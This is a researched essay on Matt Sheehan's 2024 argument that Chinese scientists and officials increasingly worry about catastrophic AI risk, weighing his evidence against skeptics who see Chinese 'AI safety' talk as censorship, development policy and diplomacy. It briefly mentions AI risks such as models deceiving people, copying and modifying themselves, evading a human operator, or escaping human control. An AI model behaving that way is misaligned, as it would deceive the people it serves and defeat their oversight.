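# Matt Sheehan's "China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly" and its skeptics

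## What did the essay claim, and what did it leave open?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. By 2024 it was a research field of its own in the West, and the United States and the United Kingdom had set up government institutes to test models for such dangers. It was harder to tell whether anyone influential in China shared the worry. Matt Sheehan addresses that question in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an essay that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published on 27 August 2024. Sheehan, a Carnegie fellow who studies Chinese AI policy, works from Chinese-language sources and from fieldwork in China, where he once lived for six years.

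Sheehan asked only what Chinese scientists and officials believe about the danger from AI. He took no side on whether that danger is real. AI scientists around the world disagree about it, and some people in AI policy think talk of future catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already does.

### Three claims, with less confidence in each

Sheehan argued that leading Chinese computer scientists had come to share the worry about catastrophic AI risk, and that their worry was now reaching top policymakers. He argued that the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) might act on it.

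Sheehan was most confident about the scientists, which was reasonable because they had put their names to papers and joint statements. He wrote that there was "mounting evidence" of shared concern, beginning around 2020 and growing quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Sheehan was more tentative about the second step, writing that the concern "appears to be gaining some traction" in top policy circles. His main evidence was a line calling for oversight of AI safety in the Third Plenum decision, the Party leadership's July 2024 blueprint for economic and social policy. He read the decision and the official commentaries on it, and concluded that they gave a "mixed picture" of the Party's thinking.

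Sheehan thought the Party planned to act. It seemed to class AI with large-scale threats to public safety and to want to reduce the risk. But he could not say which risks it had in mind or what rules and tests it would use, and he told readers to judge by what the government did next.

According to Sheehan, China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States in advanced AI as they were about safety. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which Sheehan took to mean that catching up would remain one of China's top priorities. He expected safety work to grow alongside that effort, but he did not suggest that Beijing would give up any capability for the sake of safety.

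The essay did not declare that Beijing had been converted to AI safety, though it is commonly read that way. The title encourages that reading, as does a sentence near the top in which Sheehan wrote that "China" shares the concerns, without saying who in China. Three weeks later, Alex Colville interviewed him for the China Media Project in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). The introduction describes officials as "coming to terms with" AI's "existential capabilities," but Sheehan's own answers were more careful. When Colville asked what the Party's top leaders understand about AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know." He thought one could learn a little from the people they listen to, such as Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist and by then a vocal advocate of AI safety. Outsiders had to infer whether Yao's warnings reached the leadership.

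Sheehan himself went further later in the same conversation, describing loss of control and catastrophic risk as things "the elite level of politicians are worried about." This was more than he had claimed in the essay and more than his evidence supported.

Sheehan has mostly kept the hedge, though. In May 2026, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said that before that spring's alarm over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it. In September he told Derek Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that American safety advocates had long tended to think AI as capable as people was close, and that China's political leadership had not. In November, writing with Sophie Zhuang (2026) in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, he found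 much of the Chinese tech and policy community skeptical of "pacing," the proposal by heads of American AI companies to deliberately slow the most advanced development, though the two took care to distinguish skepticism from rejection.

### One word for safety and security

Much of the difficulty comes from the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security." An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to keep machines under human control, protect a model from hackers, or stop it from producing text on politically sensitive subjects.

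Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear and chooses one of the two words where the context makes it clear. Often the context shows that the term does not refer to frontier AI safety. Chinese leaders had said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable," a formula Xi Jinping used in a 2018 speech, and Sheehan took this to be about national security and sovereign control over the technology. He similarly read the "safety/security evaluations" in China's first AI regulations as checks for content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. In an earlier paper, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he had noted the same ambiguity in the self-assessments that companies must complete for the algorithm registry, a government database of how their algorithms are trained and used.

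He told Colville that the Party's use of "safety" in AI had changed by 2024. It used to mean ideological security, political stability and control of content. Over the previous year, the phrase "AI safety" (人工智能安全) had begun to appear alongside mentions of large industrial accidents, which is much closer to the Western sense. He thought deepfakes fell entirely outside this newer concept and were a compliance matter for the internet regulator.

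This is a sensible way to read an ambiguous word, but it leaves much to the reader's judgment of context. The skeptics, who doubt that concern about catastrophic risk shapes Party-state priorities, judge the same contexts differently.

### Who makes AI policy

Who uses the word also matters. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, wrote the country's first binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and then chatbots. According to Sheehan's 2023 paper, the CAC brings an issue to the Party's Central Committee and, if the committee approves, drafts the text, often with help from experts at think tanks under other ministries. Those ministries co-sign the final rule, which gives them a stake in it and helps with enforcement. But the CAC exists to control online content, and Sheehan thought it an open question whether it could keep leading AI regulation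 once regulators turned to frontier AI research.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is concerned mainly with research and development. In September 2021 its expert committee on AI governance issued ethical norms that called for humans to keep control of AI. Sheehan told Colville that before ChatGPT, MOST was the only part of the government to raise such issues. But the norms were not legally binding, and MOST played a small part in the binding rules of the time. It did not co-sign the rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes.

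The Party leadership sits above both. Sheehan found no sign that Xi personally decided AI regulation up to 2023. State media had not described him as directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising character of his usual interventions. Xi set the overall direction and could veto whatever he disliked, but others filled in the detail. Foreigners tend to assume that Xi decides everything, and he has come close on some matters, such as the "zero Covid" lockdowns and the cancelled stock listing of the payments company Ant Group.

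That arrangement was already shifting when the essay came out. Sheehan told Colville that from the 2023 measures on generative AI onward, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct role, because they now saw AI governance as a matter of national power rather than chiefly one of managing public opinion. This shift supports his thesis, because it makes a line about AI safety in a leadership document significant. But his account of how AI rules get made, which he built from a period when the leadership mostly stayed out of the process, may be a poorer guide to what comes next.

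### How a scientist's worry could become policy

The step from the first claim to the second depends on scientists having more influence in Beijing than in Washington, as Sheehan argued they do. Otherwise, their alarm would be weak evidence of the state's views. He wrote that technology executives often dominate American debates about AI policy, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University scholar of technology policy, chaired the MOST committee that wrote the 2021 norms and later co-signed a warning about extreme AI risks with leading Western scientists.

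Sheehan's 2023 paper makes the argument at greater length, describing a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists then argue over solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas." Finally, the ministries turn some of those ideas into rules. The order is loose, and proposals move back and forth between layers. Sheehan found that most of the activity on AI had taken place in the last two layers, and that he could often trace a provision back to a particular academic or think tank. Nobody will press a solution that contradicts Xi's expressed wishes, but the debate was otherwise unusually open, perhaps because the subject was technical and new and the ministries had not yet taken fixed positions.

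His follow-up, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), gives an example. In 2020, a magazine article about food-delivery workers and the algorithm that dictated their routes and delivery times went viral in China. The article drew on research by Chinese labor sociologists. Within a year, public anger had led to provisions on worker scheduling in the draft rules for recommendation algorithms.

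The same research complicates the contrast with executives, because Chinese companies may have influence even when they are quiet in public. They are also part of the "world of ideas" and can be effective there. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, disliked having its products discussed as deepfakes, so it published reports on "deep synthesis", and the blander term ended up in the title of the regulation. Sheehan told Colville that the CAC weakened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 after other parts of the bureaucracy objected on behalf of the industry.

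A larger gap is that both of the regulations Sheehan traced in detail began with the Party's own long-standing concern about online content. Scholars and journalists widened the rules, and a company renamed one of them, but the Party had already decided that it had a problem. On frontier AI safety, scientists would have to convince the leadership of a problem it had not seen for itself, which is harder. The funnel makes this plausible, but neither regulation is an example of it.

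### What Sheehan drew from it

Sheehan thought binding international agreements on frontier AI were "a long shot." Each government has good reason to suspect the other, and if extraordinarily powerful systems are coming, the pressure to build them first will be immense.

Sheehan saw more room for narrow technical exchange about how to test for and reduce dangers that cross borders. Some safety technologies are worth sharing even with an enemy. During the Cold War, he wrote, the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch or explosion would have been a disaster for Americans too. He acknowledged that the parallel is incomplete. No comparable technology exists for AI, and if someone invented one, sharing it would still face technical, strategic and political obstacles. Both sides would also first have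 to recognize a common threat. His conclusion, more modest than the essay's title suggests, was that this recognition looked closer than it had a year earlier.

Sheehan has since developed the idea further. On a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he used the example of permissive action links, control devices meant to keep a nuclear weapon from firing by accident, and stressed that countries can share such methods without trusting each other. Each country would regulate AI for its own reasons and tell the other what had worked. By July 2026, when the US and Chinese governments had agreed to open a dialogue on AI, he was calling this "AI safety in parallel." In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he treated binding agreements as a bonus and emphasized comparing tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading a human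 operator.

Knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it, so Sheehan proposed weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He thought a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. He did not want American officials to take Chinese assurances on faith, though he thought that a long enough conversation usually makes it obvious whether the other side has done serious work on a risk. He wrote that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser American controls on chip exports.

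## What evidence did the essay offer, and how much does each piece show?

### The scientists' warnings

Sheehan cites, as an early sign of concern, a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any mental task a person can. Its authors included Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI lab. As Sheehan describes it, they feared that an AGI could keep improving itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic."

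Western researchers had made the same argument for years, and Sheehan cites the paper because of Gao's standing. Few Chinese scientists get closer to the leadership. Gao sat on several of the government's high-level science advisory bodies, and as of August 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party. But that session took place in 2018, three years before his paper appeared, according to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Sheehan offers no evidence that Gao repeated the paper's warning to the leaders.

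The paper was rough. Logogram's newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines what appears to be the same paper, which Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also co-wrote. The paper's list of dangers broadly matches earlier Western lists: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine "consciousness". Its remedies are muddled. It proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give an AGI human values, but the next paragraph calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only emulating a whole human brain would work. The paper is good evidence that well-placed Chinese scientists knew the argument by 2021 and took it seriously enough to publish on it, but poor evidence that they had a research program.

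Andrew Yao's warnings are stronger evidence. Yao spent thirty years at American universities and won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, before returning to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. Graduates of the very selective class he created there have founded leading AI companies. He began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and in 2023 he spoke about it more often and more urgently.

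In October 2023, Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as co-authors of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress." They warned that unchecked AI could end in mass death and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity," and they called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The paper was not binding, but the danger it describes is clear, whereas officials who call for *anquan* nearly always leave doubt about which danger they mean. Xue's involvement may support Sheehan's argument more than Yao's, since Xue had already chaired the MOST committee on AI governance.

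Shortly afterwards, Yao and three other prominent Chinese computer scientists signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. Yao had convened the first meeting with Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former Baidu president now at Tsinghua. The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether," according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. They wanted governments to require registration and outside safety audits for models above a certain level of capability. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines for developers of frontier AI. This time the signatories included a chief executive, Peng Zhang of Zhipu AI, one of China's leading model developers.

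IDAIS has no power over any government or company. But it has lasted, which counts against the idea that its Chinese members were following a fashion. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang again took part in its fifth meeting, held in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute Zhang founded. The participants warned that within a year, people with limited technical skill could have some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now.

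Scientists can have other reasons for such statements. The Logogram writer thinks it plausible that some Chinese experts talk about AI safety mainly to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. The writer is most suspicious of those who took up the subject late and say little of substance. Scientists can also have a financial motive. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has long warned about unreliable AI and is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

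A more cynical theory is that the Chinese state had the scientists give these warnings to lull foreigners. The Logogram writer rejects this because most of the statements in the post come from Chinese-language talks and articles for Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. That is a good reply, but it only partly defends Sheehan's essay, whose most prominent examples are joint statements with Westerners. The speeches at home are better evidence of sincerity. However, prominent Chinese intellectuals seldom contradict the Party in public but have considerable freedom on questions it has not settled. When several of them warn of catastrophe, an outsider can infer that the leadership allows the subject, but not that it agrees with them.

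### What the companies did

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which leading AI developers pledged to put safeguards on their large models. The pledge was voluntary, and a young company seeking customers and standing abroad had an obvious reason to sign alongside its most famous rivals. A group of Chinese companies made commitments at home only in December 2024, after the essay came out.

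Sheehan also reported that Chinese researchers were publishing more work on frontier safety problems, such as how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend, but that most of it came from universities. China's leading AI companies published relatively little, unlike their American counterparts. This weakens his case, because the people with the strongest worries were mostly not building the most capable models, and academic papers do not change how companies train their next systems.

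The scientists also disagreed with one another. At the July 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent AI gathering, Gao, the scientist with the best-documented access to the Politburo, described AGI as a distant possibility. Yao and Bowen Zhou, the new head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research toward safety.

Zhou had the money and staff to act on his view. The Logogram writer credits his lab with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. At the conference, the lab and a group of influential policy advisers also published a report urging governments to pay for safety research and share the results as a public good. Zhou argues for what he calls the "AI-45° Law," under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a diagonal line on a graph. This can be achieved by speeding up safety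 work without slowing capability. A government determined to overtake the United States could accept that without giving up much, so its support for Zhou's lab is only weak evidence that officials are alarmed.

### "Human control," from a ministry to Xi

On the state's side, Sheehan's best example of an idea moving upward is a single phrase in one of the MOST committee's six norms of September 2021, a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control." Because the norms were the work of one ministry's advisers, they did not commit the leadership to anything.

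In October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles for international AI rules. It contained nearly the same words, that AI should always remain under human control. Sheehan took this as the moment when the top leadership adopted the principle.

The phrase "human control" contrasts people with machines, which makes it more specific than the older demand that AI be "controllable," which could easily mean controllable by China and not by foreign suppliers. It had also appeared in Chinese diplomacy before Xi used it. In July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments." His speech is among the statements collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from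 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superhuman AI.

But the initiative was written for foreign governments and placed no duty on any Chinese developer. Xi used it to call for a new institution to govern AI, under discussion at the United Nations, where China has more influence than it does in groups led by Washington. In its opening, China asks countries to give development and security equal weight, and China (2025) was still submitting the text to a UN panel two years later as its standing position. Also, no government is likely to announce that it opposes human control of AI. Xi's endorsement made the principle respectable in Chinese policy and allowed officials to cite it, but it doesn't show how much the leadership would give up to uphold it.

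Sheehan also does not show how the phrase "human control" got from one text to another. In his work on earlier regulations, he could often trace a provision back to a particular scholar. For this phrase, his only evidence is a close resemblance between two texts written two years apart.

A few weeks after Xi's announcement, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at MOST and a former AI researcher, to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China and twenty-eight other parties, including the United States and the European Union, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan treated this evidence cautiously. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of making the rules. Signing kept China involved in the international discussions. A government would have signed whether it feared AI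 or only exclusion, so the signature doesn't show which China feared.

The essay leaves out a telling document from inside the regulatory system. In February 2024, TC260, the technical committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the CAC, issued guidance on the safety assessments that companies must complete for generative AI. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng (2024) pointed out that the committee advised companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy and modify themselves, or help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The committee set no concrete tests for any of these. When it drafted a national standard from the guidance in May, it dropped the long-term risks. Officials had evidently read the same literature as the scientists but had not yet decided to make companies act on it.

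### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

The Third Plenum decision is a different kind of evidence because the Party leadership was using it to instruct its own officials. The Central Committee adopted it on 18 July 2024 and set 2029 as the deadline for its reforms, according to *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), an analysis by NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature.

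The clause on AI safety in the document from the Communist Party of China's Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence," while Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official translators chose the softer word "oversight" for *jianguan* (监管), which also covers regulation, and they spelled out a purpose that the Chinese leaves implicit. Other translators have written "AI security" instead of "AI safety," which changes the emphasis of the clause.

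The clause's wording is ambiguous, so Sheehan looked at where the drafters had put it. It is in the chapter on national security, in the last sentence of a paragraph on public security governance. That sentence also covers cybersecurity, and the rest of the paragraph covers emergency response, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Generative AI appears eleven paragraphs earlier, in the chapter on culture, next to the management of online public opinion. Sheehan concluded "with confidence" that the safety clause referred to large-scale threats like natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics, rather than to chatbot output.

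This inference is sound about what the clause doesn't cover, because the drafters had already dealt with generative AI under propaganda and the internet and had no need to mention it again beside biosafety. It is weaker about what the clause does cover. The clause shares a sentence with cybersecurity, so the drafters may have been thinking partly of hackers. An AI error that shut down a power grid would also fit in a paragraph about disasters, even if the AI remained under human control. The clause's position suggests how much harm worried the drafters, but not what they thought would cause it.

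Other readers treated the two passages together. Alex Colville's *Responding to AI Risks* (China Media Project, 2024) presented the safety system as a step toward the decision's goal for generative AI. It discussed a framework that TC260 had just released, two weeks after Sheehan's essay. The framework covered threats to "ideological security" and ended a long list of risks with the possibility that AI might compete with humans for control. It was not binding, but it suggests that the distinction the Party's drafters made in the decision could blur once TC260, the CAC's own committee, took up the work.

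The Party's commentaries were no clearer. Sheehan mentions an official explainer that referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations but not to the dangers that Western safety researchers discuss. His description matches an entry in a study guide from two Party publishing houses, which Interpret: China translated as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The entry omits loss of control and AI-made weapons. But its compilers also wrote that AI may carry security risks that are hard to foresee, that China should learn from the human habit of "development first, governance later," and that it should give up careless growth "at the expense of safety." This language is stronger than Sheehan's summary suggests, though it doesn't name a catastrophe.

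The guide also argues that regulating AI will make growth better and help China lead global AI governance. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, the Chinese economists Zhang and Li (2025) likewise treat the new system as both a response to risk and a way to release new economic growth. It is also uncertain how closely the guide reflects Xi's own views. Ng described the official study materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, while the translators of the *100 Questions* credit only teams at the two publishers.

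The article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer than the study guide to the Western idea of AI safety. According to Sheehan, it stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology." The study guide alone would leave reasonable doubt that the Party was considering frontier AI safety at all, and the article weakens that doubt. But an opinion piece, even in that newspaper, only proposes how to interpret the decision and does not bind the ministries that carry it out.

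The official most likely to carry it out, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen, discussed other topics before safety when he explained the decision to the state news agency Xinhua on 12 August. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he spoke first of developing China's own large models and computing power, then of applications, and then of keeping to safety/security "bottom lines" through standards.

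Sheehan grew more cautious about the clause over these weeks. In his first reaction on social media, quoted in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, he called it "the clearest indication we've seen" that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership, and added, "Big deal, imho." By late August he was calling the clause "brief, but potentially consequential" and the overall picture mixed. *The Economist* was more confident that same week, writing that Xi had sent his "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously." Sheehan's later view fits the evidence better. The clause shows that the leadership wanted someone to regulate the safety of AI and thought of the subject alongside disasters, but not that it had accepted the scientists' account of what could go wrong.

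### From the scientists to the leadership

Sheehan wrote that "with many of the country's elite scientists warning of these risks," the Party and government began to issue stronger statements. This implies that the warnings helped to produce the statements, but the dates only partly support that. Yao and Xue's joint paper, the first IDAIS statement and Xi's initiative all came out in October 2023. Officials do not draft a presidential initiative in a few days, so the paper and the IDAIS statement, the two most famous warnings, can hardly have caused it. Earlier warnings might have, including Yao's talks and a day-long forum on frontier safety that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held that June.

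China's leaders may instead have been responding to other countries. The study guide's entry on AI safety mentions American safety standards, European legislation and the British summit, and says that China should help to lead global governance. It mentions no Chinese scientists, but party texts rarely credit advisers by name, so the omission proves little. Still, after watching rivals set up AI safety bodies, China's leaders might have wanted one of their own even if Yao had never given a talk.

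Including AI safety in the decision also doesn't show that it is a top priority. The decision contains about 300 reform measures and, by Bit Wise's count, mentions AI four times. In one of the other mentions, the drafters promise to support AI as a strategic industry. They named seven laws for the legislature to pass or amend, including a finance law and an environmental code, but no law on AI. They also didn't name an agency to run the new safety system or say what it should test.

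The Politburo's later choice of lecturer is also suggestive. Its next study session on AI, in April 2025, featured Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who, according to Concordia AI, had rarely spoken in public about large models. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, one contributor interpreted Xi's message as prioritizing the use of AI across the economy, in the belief that this could win China the competition without a race to AGI. Leaders who do not expect AGI soon have less reason to rank its dangers highly, however much they respect Yao.

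The strongest later support for Sheehan's link is tentative. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied CnAISDA, the safety association that Yao and Xue helped build, and concluded from a speech by Xi that the group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership." Like the earlier inference about "human control," this one relied on similar language. Nobody outside the leadership has produced a memo, a meeting record or an official's account showing that a scientist's warning changed a decision.

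## Why do skeptics doubt that this concern shapes Party-state priorities?

Skeptics attribute the leadership's talk of AI safety mainly to censorship, the race to catch up with the United States and diplomacy, more than to the influence of Chinese scientists. They also doubt that China's leaders expect the kind of AI that Yao warns about. Alex Colville responds to Sheehan by name. The others dispute the general idea that Beijing has come to fear frontier AI, and some of their best evidence comes from Sheehan's later work.

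### Safety as political control

Colville replied in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project. He thought Western researchers were imagining that China's views on safety had converged with theirs. He cited Sheehan's argument that Chinese policy documents had begun to use "AI safety" in the international sense, but he spent more of the article on a piece by Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie.

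In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared them with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises, sometimes in identical language. In both, companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to provoke dangerous behavior, and to be open about what the models can do. Singer also thought the sponsors gave the pledge weight. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. The alliance's earlier recommendations had contributed to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

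The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines for dangerous abilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one, but Singer noted that the Chinese pledge had no red lines. He suggested that they might have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Their absence makes the pledge weak, because companies promised to look for severe threats without saying which ones would make them stop.

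Colville compared the pledge with a standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. The standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks" that developers must guard against. Some match international concerns, but violations of "core socialist values," such as undermining national unity, come first. Developers must also red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least once a month. Nobody can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and passing its standards.

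One of the main bodies behind the standard also helped write a set of sample questions. Some test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, or academic research and public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism." Colville reported that ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to the standard, and inferred that it was probably a fair guide to what they meant by "safety" in the pledge.

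He then asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's named no programs and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model denied that Taiwan had democratized when Colville asked about it.

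The chatbot test shows that the companies follow the content rules, which neither Sheehan nor Singer had denied. The overlap in membership is also weak evidence, because one would expect China's biggest AI companies to take part in both projects whatever each was for. The history of the standard is stronger evidence for Colville's view, because the standard appears to be the finished version of the TC260 draft that left out long-term risks. Officials could have made companies test for those risks but made them test for political errors instead.

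All this weakens Singer's reading of the pledge more than Sheehan's reading of the Third Plenum decision, because Sheehan had already excluded content control from his. A government can censor chatbots and also fear losing control of them. Sheehan also didn't think censorship was fading. He told Colville in 2024 that he had expected the CAC to be easing off, but that Chinese entrepreneurs said officials constantly tested their models and changed the limits on content from week to week.

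Channing Lee, of the American think tank the Special Competitive Studies Project, makes a version of the argument that is harder to answer because it depends less on the meaning of one word. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Lee argues that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, whereas Americans debate safety against speed. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, care most about control, while MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, push for speed. People in China who work on frontier risks appear to have much less authority than either camp. Chinese developers also have a more pressing worry than future dangerous capabilities, because a politically sensitive answer from a model can put their business at risk now.

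Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare," and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He called for stronger Party leadership and better risk monitoring, but not for a slowdown. Catherine Thorbecke drew a similar conclusion from Chen's essay. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), she wrote that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is people using AI to tear society apart.

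A security minister would be likely to start with political security, so the essay is a better guide to his ministry's priorities than to the whole leadership's. Lee also accepts that loss of control has a place in Chinese policy, and notes that the CAC's latest governance framework recognizes it. But Lee reasonably asks whose control Xi means by "human control". The Party can sincerely want humans to control AI and mean, above all, that the Party should control it.

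### Development first

The slogan Sheehan quoted in 2024, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," relies on *anquan* meaning both "safety" and "security." If falling behind is a failure of *anquan*, a safeguard that slows development can make the country less safe. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI policy, used the slogan as the title of an analysis of China's generative AI rules.

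A more official and neutral-sounding phrase, "attach equal importance to development and security," changes meaning depending on which priority dominated before it. Sheehan tentatively traces its history in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. In about 2014, under Xi, it meant paying more attention to security than earlier leaders had. By the time it appeared in the 2023 rules on generative AI, security had dominated technology policy for three years, so it meant paying more attention to growth.

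That reversal fits a pattern that *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes. China's leaders treat technology as a source of economic growth and loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, they wanted to catch up and barely regulated AI. Chinese companies then came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, and the economy rebounded from the first lockdowns, so the Party felt able to crack down on China's technology companies.

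ChatGPT ended that confidence in November 2022, a month after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The economy was also in trouble, and by June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 percent. The CAC's draft rules on generative AI would have required developers to guarantee that their training data and their models' output were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. The CAC softened the rules within three months. The NDRC was the second of seven agencies to sign the final version, and the government put off a comprehensive AI law.

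DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made leaders confident again, but the economy stayed weak. The two pressures conflicted for the first time since 2017, and Singer and Sheehan did not predict which would prevail.

Fear of catastrophe explains almost none of these swings. The leaders were mostly tightening and loosening their control over information and companies. Singer and Sheehan wrote that China's progress toward frontier safety before 2025 was slow and "largely limited to its scientific expert community." They saw frontier safety as a rising concern after that, but this is still a considerable concession from Sheehan, given his 2024 essay.

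The timing of the Third Plenum decision is one point in Sheehan's favor. It came out in July 2024, while Beijing was loosening its rules to help companies catch up. A new promise of AI oversight went against that trend, so the drafters probably had a reason for it beyond the usual cycle. However, the promise was too vague to have slowed any company down.

Current targets also support the skeptics' view. Under the "AI+" initiative, the government's plan to spread AI through the economy, Beijing wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee adds that the Chinese military's published doctrine shows little sign of anyone arguing for restraint.

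Sheehan replies that he said much of this himself. A government can rank a danger below other priorities and still work on it, as most governments do with most dangers. But the ranking predicts that Beijing will accept only safety work that sacrifices little AI capability. A pledge to test models without setting red lines fits that prediction.

### Safety as diplomacy

Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk (2026) focus more on what China gains abroad. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* describes a series of Chinese proposals for governing AI internationally. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came in 2023, followed by a 2024 plan to help other countries build AI capacity. China then announced the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, promising to guide the technology's safe development worldwide. Chinese diplomats present such plans as public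 goods, and talk of "inclusiveness" and development appeals to poorer countries.

Wong and Fedasiuk think China could gain money as well as prestige from taking part in global AI governance. If other governments adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell their models there and American companies will face higher costs. The standards would also reflect Chinese politics. For instance, a safety benchmark from MIIT's think tank has a "content safety" category that covers territorial sovereignty and historical issues. They concede that China's participation may be more symbolic than substantive, but say China would benefit even so.

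Private talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, support the skeptics. According to Singer and Sheehan, the United States brought some of its most technical people to discuss AI safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign-policy officials with other priorities. The talks stalled. If the Chinese government had been worried mainly about dangerous models, it would probably have sent more people with technical expertise.

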